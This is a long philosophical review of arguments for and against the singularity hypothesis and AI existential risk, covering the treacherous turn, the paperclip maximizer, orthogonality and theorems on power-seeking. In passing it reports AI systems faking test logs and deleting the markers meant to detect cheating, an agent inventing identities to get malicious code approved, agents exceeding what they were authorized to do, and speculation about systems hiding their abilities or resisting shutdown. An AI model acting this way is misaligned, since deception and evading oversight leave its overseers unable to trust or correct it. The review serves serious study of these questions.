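Brooks thinks that people who argue about artificial general intelligence are in Newton's position. When he doubts that we should fear it, they tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. "That is not an argument," he answers. Forecasts about familiar technology, by contrast, can be shown to be false. The music storage in a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and Brooks used to extend the trend for his laboratory's sponsors. Extending it to 2017 gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256.

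Brooks is right about the argument he describes, because no obstacle can count against the hypothesis if a defender answers each one by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it. But Good and Chalmers don't argue like this, and Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits. A useful question for any defender is what a superintelligence could *not* do. It could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses or send a message faster than light. It is much less obvious whether it could develop a drug without clinical trials, so a defender who says it could needs to give evidence.

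Not knowing the limits of technology doesn't help the sceptic either. Newton would probably have denied that a handheld device could let him talk to someone in India.

### Danaher and the treacherous turn

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher found a subtler form of immunity to disproof in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might have goals that conflict with ours. We might not discover them even if we took the obvious precaution of keeping the system in a closed, simulated world until it had behaved well in many trials. A dangerous system might realize it was being tested, behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and only then act on its real goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The system might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities.

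Danaher compares this with a debate about God. Many atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good. Some suffering seems to serve none, such as that of a deer burning unseen in a forest fire, so they conclude that God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists agree that the suffering seems pointless but say we can't infer that it is, because humans know too little about what goods are possible. In both debates, believers say we can't infer how things are from how they seem, because the mind in question far exceeds our own.

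This defence can create serious problems for sceptical theists. Their critics describe a walker who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If the walker has no idea whether suffering serves a greater good, he has no idea whether to help. Danaher asks what problems the treacherous turn creates for Bostrom. If an AI system can hide its abilities, one may be doing so already, and Danaher wonders whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-show program Watson might be biding its time.

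Danaher sees two ways to respond. We might find this absurd and conclude that Bostrom must revise his idea, since we sensibly plan for tomorrow even though, as David Hume pointed out, past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise again. Or we might decide that Bostrom is right, and that we should worry more than he does and stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He wants both sides to say how probable a scenario must be before it deserves attention, and adds that legitimate concerns about AI risk can easily survive his criticism.

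Suppose that a system has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and that a safe system always behaves well. If a dangerous system would also pass every test, the chance of danger is still 20 per cent after fifty passes, as Bostrom's argument requires. If a dangerous system had a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, independently of the others, fifty passes would reduce the chance of danger to about 2 per cent. Good behaviour is therefore worthless as evidence only if a dangerous system would never fail a test. Anyone who expects dangerous systems to misbehave sometimes, and so treats misbehaviour as a sign of danger, must also accept that a clean record makes danger at least a little less likely.

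Present AI systems do get caught deceiving people. Fortune (2025) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own code, which faked test logs. When its makers tried to stop this, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the cheating. They caught it because they had a complete record of the code changes, which it couldn't alter. In August 2026, according to Axios, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that an Anthropic agent had invented identities during an unusually permissive test and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. These cases show that AI systems deceive people and do it badly enough to be noticed, although we hear only about the deceptions that somebody detected.

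The record of code changes also points to the best reply to the charge that the hypothesis is immune to testing. A hypothesis can be hard to test in one way and easier to test in another. A competent spy behaves exactly like a loyal colleague, so an intelligence agency shouldn't infer from loyal behaviour that it has no spies, but it can check bank accounts. Researchers can likewise inspect a system's internal workings, or copy it and run the copies in different situations. Bostrom expects a sufficiently intelligent system to disguise its thinking as well as its behaviour. That would defeat inspection only if the system were already far ahead of its inspectors, so it is a much greater worry if intelligence grows suddenly than if researchers first spend years catching deception by weaker systems.

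Danaher's argument is about whether a particular system is safe, not whether an intelligence explosion will happen. It bears on the second question only if a superintelligence hides its abilities, because a lack of visible progress would then be no evidence that an explosion hadn't happened. Even then, an explosion that relied on more hardware would leave traces in orders for chips and electricity.

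### How the defenders' dates have fared

Some defenders have given dates, with mixed results. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No superhuman intelligence existed in 2023, although a defender could argue that the means did, since companies already had the basic methods they use now. Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability for that range, but by his own standard he will have been wrong if 2031 begins without a superhuman intelligence.

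Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. In 2002 he made the first prediction testable by betting the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a version of Turing's test by 2029. Three judges are to question the machine and the human participants by text for two hours each. This is a demanding test of conversation, but a machine could pass it and still do worse than people at other tasks. Kurzweil has no comparable test for his 2045 prediction.

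*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is much more specific. It describes month by month how AI systems surpass the best human programmers by March 2027 and become superintelligent around the end of that year. When the authors later graded their predictions for 2025, they put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that ratio held throughout, AI systems would surpass the best programmers in the spring of 2028 and become superintelligent in the spring of 2029. The authors graded their own work, and the percentage depends on how they weighted many different predictions. Still, few forecasts about AI are precise enough to be checked in this way.

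Musk's record is worse. Marcus recalls that Musk promised artificial general intelligence by 2025, which didn't happen, and that within weeks of the deadline Musk announced the singularity instead. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the forecasts of people who fear AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". Musk's forecast fits that description, but *AI 2027* does not. It got the direction right, though it predicted a pace for 2025 about one and a half times the actual one. The people Mock criticizes also warned for years that AI systems would do things their makers didn't intend, and the attack on Hugging Face was a clear case of this.

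### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Marcus and Pinker also made predictions, several of which soon proved false. Marcus had noticed that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. A year later GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI still couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander, Pinker's opponent, chose these examples, but Pinker doesn't dispute the general point. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies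 would release them.

In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Language models have since improved enormously, so on the natural reading he was wrong. He can reply that he meant reliability, and that models still make things up, but then "wall" needs a definition as much as "singularity" does. His recent claims are easier to check. He says superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade, and he has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. By Marcus's count, AI can now do no more than two of them.

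Brooks wrote in 2017 that AI research seemed stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years before, and he called the success of deep learning "an isolated event". Neither judgment has held up well. To his credit, he also published predictions with dates. Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying he meant them to "inject some reality" into the excitement. But a prediction with a distant date can be as hard to test as one with no date. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Robin Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain within about a century if engineers manage to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they don't, so almost none of his readers will live to see whether he was right.

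Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have mostly predicted dates that were too early, and sceptics have underestimated what the next few AI models would do. Both errors are compatible with rapid progress that hasn't yet led to a singularity. The sceptics were wrong about how capable AI would become, but this doesn't refute Walsh or Thorstad, whose objections are about whether improvements in AI would accelerate further improvement.

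### What would count for or against an explosion

Good claimed that an intelligence explosion will follow if machines surpass people at designing machines. While people still direct the research, the absence of an explosion is therefore only weak evidence against his claim. The decisive evidence would come after AI had taken over the research, but the pace of research before then can also be informative.

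A good first test would be whether AI doubles the speed of AI research and sustains that speed. To apply it, a laboratory needs a fixed unit of progress, such as halving the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Suppose a halving used to take twelve months. The table gives four possible results as AI does more of the research.

| Months for each successive halving | What it would suggest |
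|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | AI has not sped up research |
| 12, 6, 8, 11 | a burst that faded |
| 12, 6, 6, 6 | a lasting but single doubling of the pace |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | an explosion under way |

The last three rows are identical for the first eighteen months, so "sustained" has to cover several halvings. Otherwise, a laboratory could mistake a burst for a lasting change. Even a lasting doubling of speed would not show that an explosion had begun, since Thorstad could accept one large gain from automation. It would refute only the view that AI can't speed up its own development much. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration by September 2026, which counts slightly against an explosion in the near future and hardly at all against a later one.

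It is harder to show that AI shortened the intervals between advances than to measure those intervals. Companies keep adding chips and staff, and either could shorten the intervals without any help from AI. A company could test AI's contribution by withholding its newest models from randomly chosen research teams and comparing how long similar projects took with and without them. It would have to accept slower work from some teams, and teams that share discoveries would make the comparison less reliable.

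The strongest evidence against an intelligence explosion would be a long run of equal or lengthening intervals between successive advances in AI, after AI had taken over nearly all the research and had enough chips for its experiments. A defender could still blame a hidden bottleneck and ask for more time. Defenders could prevent this by stating in advance how many such intervals they would accept as a refutation. Sceptics could also say how many shrinking intervals would change their minds.

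## What do thought experiments about superintelligence establish?

No one has observed a superintelligence, so writers have to imagine how one would behave. The best-known example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which wipes out humanity in the process. Physicists and philosophers have learned a good deal from imaginary cases, so critics who answer that a story is not evidence need a more specific objection.

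### Arguments in the form of stories

The philosopher of science John Norton holds that a thought experiment is simply an argument in picturesque form. We can write out its premises without the story and check whether the conclusion follows. If Norton is right, the story supports the conclusion no more than the premises do.

Galileo, for example, imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fall faster, as Aristotle taught, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster than the heavy stone. This contradiction refutes Aristotle's rule without an experiment. Galileo's further conclusion, that all bodies fall equally fast, needs the premise that nothing except weight could make a difference, which is false in air. The philosopher James Robert Brown disagrees with Norton and thinks that in a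 few cases like this one the mind grasps a law of nature directly, but it would be hard to claim such insight into machines that nobody has built.

Daniel Dennett warned that the details of a thought experiment can mislead readers. In 1980 he coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that leads readers to an intuition instead of setting out an argument. His target was John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Dennett thought that picturing a man with a book kept readers from imagining how enormous the program would have to be. He didn't reject all intuition pumps, but he advised readers to "turn the knobs", changing one detail at a time to see whether the intuition survives.

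A coherent story about a superintelligence can refute a claim that something is impossible, but it can't show how probable that thing is. Similarly, an imaginary black swan refutes the claim that swans are white by definition, because we can describe such a bird without contradiction. It doesn't show that black swans exist, or how common they are.

### The paperclip maximizer

In a 2003 essay, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. It has nothing against people, but they might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms it could use.

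Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out the argument behind such stories, which has two main premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine could use for anything, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might soon lose its intelligence. He also doesn't claim that the machine would be rational in every sense. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

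The other premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi, for instance, will calculate more of them if it keeps running, has more computers and keeps that goal.

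Written out in Norton's way, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligence could have a final goal that gives no weight to human life.
2. For almost any such goal, more resources and fewer threats would help.
3. People use resources and might be a threat.
4. So such a machine would have a reason to get rid of people, if it could do so cheaply enough.

The conclusion follows fairly well, and it refutes the ideas that a machine clever enough to be dangerous must be too wise to do harm and that a harmless-sounding goal makes a machine harmless. But it describes only what would happen if somebody built a machine of this kind. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which are easy to build.

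The outcome of the paperclip thought experiment depends heavily on its details. The machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so no number is enough. Bostrom also considers a machine whose goal is to make only 32. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because every check makes success slightly more certain. He adds that this holds only if checking has no downside by the machine's own standards. Suppose the machine is 99.9 per cent sure of its count, each check catches nine mistakes in ten, and it can correct any mistake it finds. The first check then raises its chance of success by about 0.0009, and each further check raises it by a tenth as much as the one before. If a check has a downside even a billionth as large as the value of success, the machine stops after six checks.

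The conclusion also depends on how powerful the agent is assumed to be. Bostrom grants that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has poor technology or faces rivals as strong as itself. Such an agent might do better by cooperating, but he worries that it would cooperate only as long as that served its goal.

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible and then use it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom takes a step of this kind in his paper when he writes that a machine that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This is a claim about engineering, which a thought experiment cannot support. It was a reasonable guess in 2012, when people pictured programmers writing a goal into a machine by hand.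 Today's language models learn from human writing and then from people's ratings of their answers, so a model that valued only the digits of pi might be hard to produce even on purpose.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In his September 2026 letter to Alexander, Pinker argued that the paperclip maximizer and similar stories confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, according to IT之家. He had earlier mocked people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination", a line that a reader quotes in the online discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. He thinks people have both intelligence and a desire for power because they descend from apes that competed for status and mates, but a machine has no such ancestry.

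This is true of machines, but it misses Bostrom's argument, which starts from the same warning against treating machines as people. The paperclip maximizer gets no satisfaction from ruling anyone. Bostrom compares its interest in resources to filling in a tax return. Nobody has a natural drive to do this, but people with very different aims do it to avoid trouble. The journalist Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, likewise notes that people who fear AI have long said it could kill us without malice.

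Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a better objection from Pinker. He complains that these writers begin with a couple of assumptions and then lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". An argument with many premises can be weak even when each premise is probable. If an argument has six premises and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it falls to 26 per cent.

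Some defenders have done this calculation themselves. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe into six premises. The first three are that by 2070 powerful AI agents will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. The other three are that some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people, that they will end up disempowering all of humanity, and that this will be a catastrophe. He gave the premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but by publishing them Carlsmith answered the complaint that defenders hide their assumptions. He also showed that someone can doubt most of the premises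 and still find the result alarming.

### Would it misunderstand its orders?

Pinker also finds the paperclip story incoherent. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he ridicules the idea that a machine could be smart enough to rearrange matter and outwit humanity but fail to understand what its owners meant by "make paperclips".

Richard Loosemore, who thinks an intelligence explosion is probable, had developed this objection in a 2014 paper about a "maverick nanny", a superintelligence whose makers tell it to make people happy. It decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, despite their loud protests. Loosemore points out that the nanny would know how people use the word "happy", that its makers were fallible when they put the idea into code, and that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its plan contradicts a vast amount of what it knows, yet it treats the plan as beyond question. He argues that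 a machine that ignored contradictions on this scale would make similar blunders elsewhere and would never become intelligent enough to threaten anyone.

The usual reply is that the machine can know what its makers meant without being motivated to do it. If its goal really is to raise dopamine levels, its plan is consistent with believing that people wanted something else. Similarly, humans know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and we use contraception anyway. Pinker himself wrote in 1997 that he had chosen not to have children, and that if his genes didn't like it, they could "go jump in the lake".

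Loosemore's argument does hold for a machine whose goal is to do what its makers mean by happiness, because such a machine would treat their protests as evidence that it had got the goal wrong. So the dispute is about which goals training produces. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the literal-minded machine belongs to an earlier idea of AI. He takes a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. It refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives and not to create needless harm.

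This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions much as people do. It is weaker evidence about what guides a model through a long task when nobody is asking about ethics, and if Bostrom's treacherous turn is possible, good answers may be very little evidence of that. There are also real cases of machines meeting the literal terms of a goal but not its purpose. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys it didn't need and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but replies that they mostly involve very simple systems and that none comes close to a catastrophe. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. That seems likely for mistakes of understanding,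 but wider learning wouldn't help with a machine that understood the intended goal perfectly well and had acquired a different one.

### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that a superintelligence might escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they think each claim is true only in a different sense of "intelligence", so the two can't be combined into an argument that AI poses an existential risk.

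The orthogonality thesis is about means-end reasoning, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. A chess program has plenty of it but threatens no one, because it never considers anything beyond the board. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, imagined a chess program that works out that it would play better if it had more computing power and nobody could turn it off. To reach that conclusion, the program has to stop looking for moves and consider its place in the world, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a machine that could do this couldn't also ask whether winning at chess is worth a human life.

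Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. In the doomsday story, the program can think that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the thoughts it can have from those it can't.

Defenders don't need to draw that line, however, because the machine could understand every thought on the list, including the moral ones, and still act only on those that help it win. Müller and Cannon reply that this assumes the machine can have moral insight without moral motivation, a possibility philosophers have debated since Hume and Kant. Bostrom tries to avoid taking sides by arguing that even if anyone who fully grasped morality had to act on it, a machine might be a superb planner and lack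 that kind of understanding.

Müller and Cannon also point out that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. But people usually do so by weighing one thing they care about against another, as when someone gives up chess for the sake of a child or a career. A machine with a single final goal would have nothing to weigh it against. This reply fails if moral facts can motivate us independently of what we already care about, but that view is disputed in ethics and does not follow from the meaning of intelligence.

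The two premises can therefore be combined, but only if we assume that the machine questions everything about its plans except the final goal. Bostrom stipulates this in his story, but Müller and Cannon are right that a machine with general intelligence might not be like this. They conclude only that there is no sound argument for the risk yet, and they admit that they may have missed one.

### Whether the machine has to want anything

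In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of how the reader defines the word. An essay in The Hinternet replies that the question matters for prediction, and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines wake up and acquire real intentions.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we can predict that the chess program Stockfish will defend its king without deciding whether it has a mind. But Stockfish doesn't resist when someone closes the program, even though it can't win a game while it is off. Saying that it "wants" to win therefore predicts only its moves. Anyone who argues that a machine would protect itself has to show that it forms plans about the world outside its task. That is a claim about how the machine works, and it could be true even if the machine isn't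 conscious.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that much of our technology does its job without desires, and asks why a superintelligence couldn't manage people's finances or direct air traffic in the same way. Perhaps it could, but companies now build agents that choose their own steps over many hours of work. Compared with a calculator, such an agent behaves more like something that has a goal.

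### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace the thought experiments with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. It proves that, in certain environments, keeping more options open is optimal for most goals.

Suppose a robot will end up either switched off or in one of three rooms, and it ranks these four outcomes from best to worst. Being switched off comes first in only six of the 24 possible rankings. In the other 18, the robot does better by staying on. The actual theorem covers robots that pass through many states and give less weight to later rewards, but it also relies on counting rearrangements of the rewards.

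Thorstad thinks that this counting can't predict behaviour. He describes a "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that a machine can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If we replace the robot's off state with 97 such states, a Dreamland state comes first in 97 per cent of all rankings, so by the same reasoning most robots would walk into Dreamland and stay there. If that prediction is sound, engineers have an easy way to make robots safe. If it fails because a sensible robot would regard all 97 states as much the same, the original count can't predict behaviour either.

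Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

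Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly anticipated this in 2023. They assume that a machine learns some goal that fits its training, and show that, under simplifying assumptions, it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their assumption is more realistic, since training does leave a machine's behaviour in new situations open. But they still treat which of the fitting goals a machine learns as a matter of chance, and Thorstad would say that it isn't for a system with a good grasp of human morality.

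Gallow uses decision theory to study an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He draws her desires at random from all possible ones and asks which choices they would make rational. If Sia has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. With three or more, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. A certain outcome may be exactly what she wants or exactly what she hates, while the value of an act with many possible outcomes tends to average out near the middle. For example, if one act has a certain outcome and each of two others has four equally likely outcomes, Gallow's formula gives her about a 40 per cent chance of choosing the certain act and 30 per cent for each of the others.

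Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping Sia's present desires and towards acts that leave her more choices later. He finds none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Whether these are worth pursuing depends on what she would have to give up to get them. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the milk. Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

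But Gallow gives Sia random desires that are odder than any engineers are likely to produce. We can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another that is almost identical. A machine that likes a world with a million paperclips would probably also like one with a million and one, and resources may matter more to a machine with such regular goals. Gallow has shown that rationality alone doesn't lead to most of the goals on Bostrom's list, but he leaves open whether the machines people actually build will pursue them.

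Other philosophers question particular steps. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. This is convincing when the goal changes suddenly, but less so when the agent foresees the change while it still has the old goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says the whole argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In Gallow's example, building a fleet of lorries may make Sia more likely to deliver the milk than doing nothing would, but less likely to deliver it soon than walking to the shop would.

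### How much power is enough

A machine that seeks power might seek only a little. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports the fear of extinction. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may want power without wanting to destroy every rival, since they may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

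These comparisons assume an agent with some concern for others, which a paperclip maximizer lacks. They also involve agents with limited power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds an important truth in instrumental convergence, but thinks it is more likely to predict what machines do if they can expect a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Most clerks have a selfish reason not to embezzle because they would risk prison, but an agent that could take over the world at little risk would have no such reason to hold back.

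The paperclip story therefore depends on the disputed claims about growth. A system's goals would matter enormously if it suddenly became far more capable than everyone else. But if many systems improved gradually and kept one another in check, one with strange goals might still do better by trading than by fighting.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their makers had authorized in order to complete a task. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a badly designed test was to blame for one of them, the attack on Hugging Face, and he objected to language that attributes intentions to the agents. His account may explain how the agents escaped, but the incidents still confirm that a system can take harmful steps to achieve an assigned goal without wanting power or being told to take those steps. They don't establish that such systems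 would seek unlimited power, or that most goals would lead a more capable system to do so.

### If and then

A 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion suggests testing doomsday stories by replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and seeing how much more plausible they become. People could use AI to design a deadly virus, but they could use it to develop vaccines against that virus and others. AI might also help deflect an asteroid or prevent a famine.

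Replacing extinction with rescue is a fair way to test the thought experiment. If a vivid story were enough to show that extinction is likely, another could show that rescue is likely. But the substitution doesn't work on Bostrom's argument, which relies on the claim that resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Saving people would serve only certain goals, so the optimistic version has to explain how the machine's makers would give it one of those. Extinction also leaves nobody to try again, whereas if a rescue comes ten years late, the survivors still can, though many people may suffer.

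The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a subtler mistake in "If and Then", a 2007 essay about the ethics of nanotechnology. Writers begin with a conditional claim, for instance that if engineers could one day connect brains directly to computers, other people might be able to read our thoughts. They then treat this remote possibility as a fact and conclude that we must decide now who may read whose thoughts. Nordmann objected that the imagined future distracts from the present, and that ethical attention is too scarce to devote to it.

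In a well-known passage of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom likens people who face a possible intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". He is comparing a prospect to a danger that already exists and requires immediate action. The comparison is accurate only if an intelligence explosion is a real danger, which is the point in dispute.

Still, a conditional can justify action while it remains a conditional. People insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008 by arguing that a ban on speculation would rule out some of the most important work in ethics. A simple rule shows when precaution makes sense. If a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L from p to q, it is worth taking when

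(p − q) · L > C.

If a loss would be 10,000 times as bad as the drawbacks of a precaution, the precaution is worth taking when it lowers the probability of the loss by more than one in 10,000, even if the loss is unlikely.

The rule fails when the loss L is enormous and its probability p is based only on a story. If extinction is trillions of times worse than anything we could spend, then any scenario with a tiny probability justifies any expense. So does the opposite scenario, in which the precaution prevents a machine from saving us. We therefore need some evidence for p, such as a mechanism that researchers have observed on a smaller scale, and a reason to think the precaution would lower it. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument but still think the risk worth investigating, because the stakes are high and research is comparatively cheap. Stopping all work on advanced AI would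 cost far more and would need correspondingly better evidence.

If clear warnings would appear years before machines became dangerous, governments could take modest precautions now and delay drastic ones until the warnings appeared. A sudden intelligence explosion might leave no time for that. Anyone who uses the paperclip maximizer to argue for drastic action today therefore also has to show that a sudden explosion is likely enough to matter.

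## Does the hypothesis leave out human choice and institutions?

An intelligence explosion would need chips, electricity and money, and people decide who gets them. Critics complain that writers on the singularity describe it as something that will happen whatever anyone decides. Philosophers of technology call this way of thinking technological determinism, and they debated it long before anyone applied it to AI.

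### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967). He pointed out that inventors working separately often make the same discovery at about the same time. Inventions also have to come in a certain order, since nobody could have built a nuclear power station before learning to use electricity. He also argued that machines shape society, because a steam mill needs a different workforce from a hand mill.

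Many historians and sociologists hold a rival view, that what people build and use depends on institutions, money, law and habit. A standard example is the early bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker wrote about in 1984. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and risky, while women and older riders wanted something safer. Engineers could not have worked out from mechanics alone which design was better, because that depended on the rider. The historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position, that people can steer a technology fairly easily while it is new, but that this gets harder once companies, jobs and laws depend on it.

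Kurzweil sounds the most like a determinist. He notes that computing kept getting cheaper through two world wars and the Great Depression, and infers that such events hardly affect the trend. Eden lists others who try to explain all acceleration by a single law of nature, beginning with the historian Henry Adams in 1904.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world is terrified of it. He based this claim, which also sounds determinist, on competition. He thought that a country that bans a useful advance in automation only makes sure that someone else gets it first. His prediction therefore depends on how people behave, and an agreement that everyone could enforce would make it false. Vinge also thought that people were free to set the starting conditions.

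Bostrom conjectures that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually develop every important capability that technology makes possible. Yet he also advises them to delay dangerous technologies and hurry protective ones, which makes sense only if they can change the order in which technologies arrive. Chalmers counts deliberate prevention among the things that could keep his conclusion from following. The charge of determinism therefore fits Kurzweil much better than the others. But most singularity writing allows for human choice only briefly and says almost nothing about how companies and governments choose.

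### Moore's law as a plan

Nordmann pointed out in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law as a road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it. Chipmakers and their suppliers had to prepare years ahead, so each had a reason to aim for the date the others expected. Nordmann complained that singularity writers extend the same curve to biotechnology and the study of the mind, which had no such road map. He similarly attributed the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to the spread of capitalism, an economic system that depends on growth.

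A trend that depends on a plan can still last a long time, as this one did. But the forecaster then has to work out who will go on paying for it, which can't be learned from a curve.

Nordmann also doubted that innovation had accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. He was born in 1956 and thought his own lifetime had brought much less, apart from computing and the contraceptive pill. This comparison has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because the result depends on which inventions somebody chooses. One reader replied with a long list of later inventions, from container shipping to medical scanners.

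Nordmann's doubts about brain-computer interfaces were better founded, though he overestimated the obstacles. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts expected these interfaces to reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending the bits took great concentration and that scientists knew too little about how thoughts correspond to brain processes. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported 62 words a minute from a patient who could no longer speak intelligibly, still well below the roughly 160 of ordinary conversation.

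### Floridi's two churches

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi mocks two opposing "churches". Singularitarians believe that superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent or tame it. "AItheists" reply that computers only manipulate symbols, so AI does not exist and cannot cause problems.

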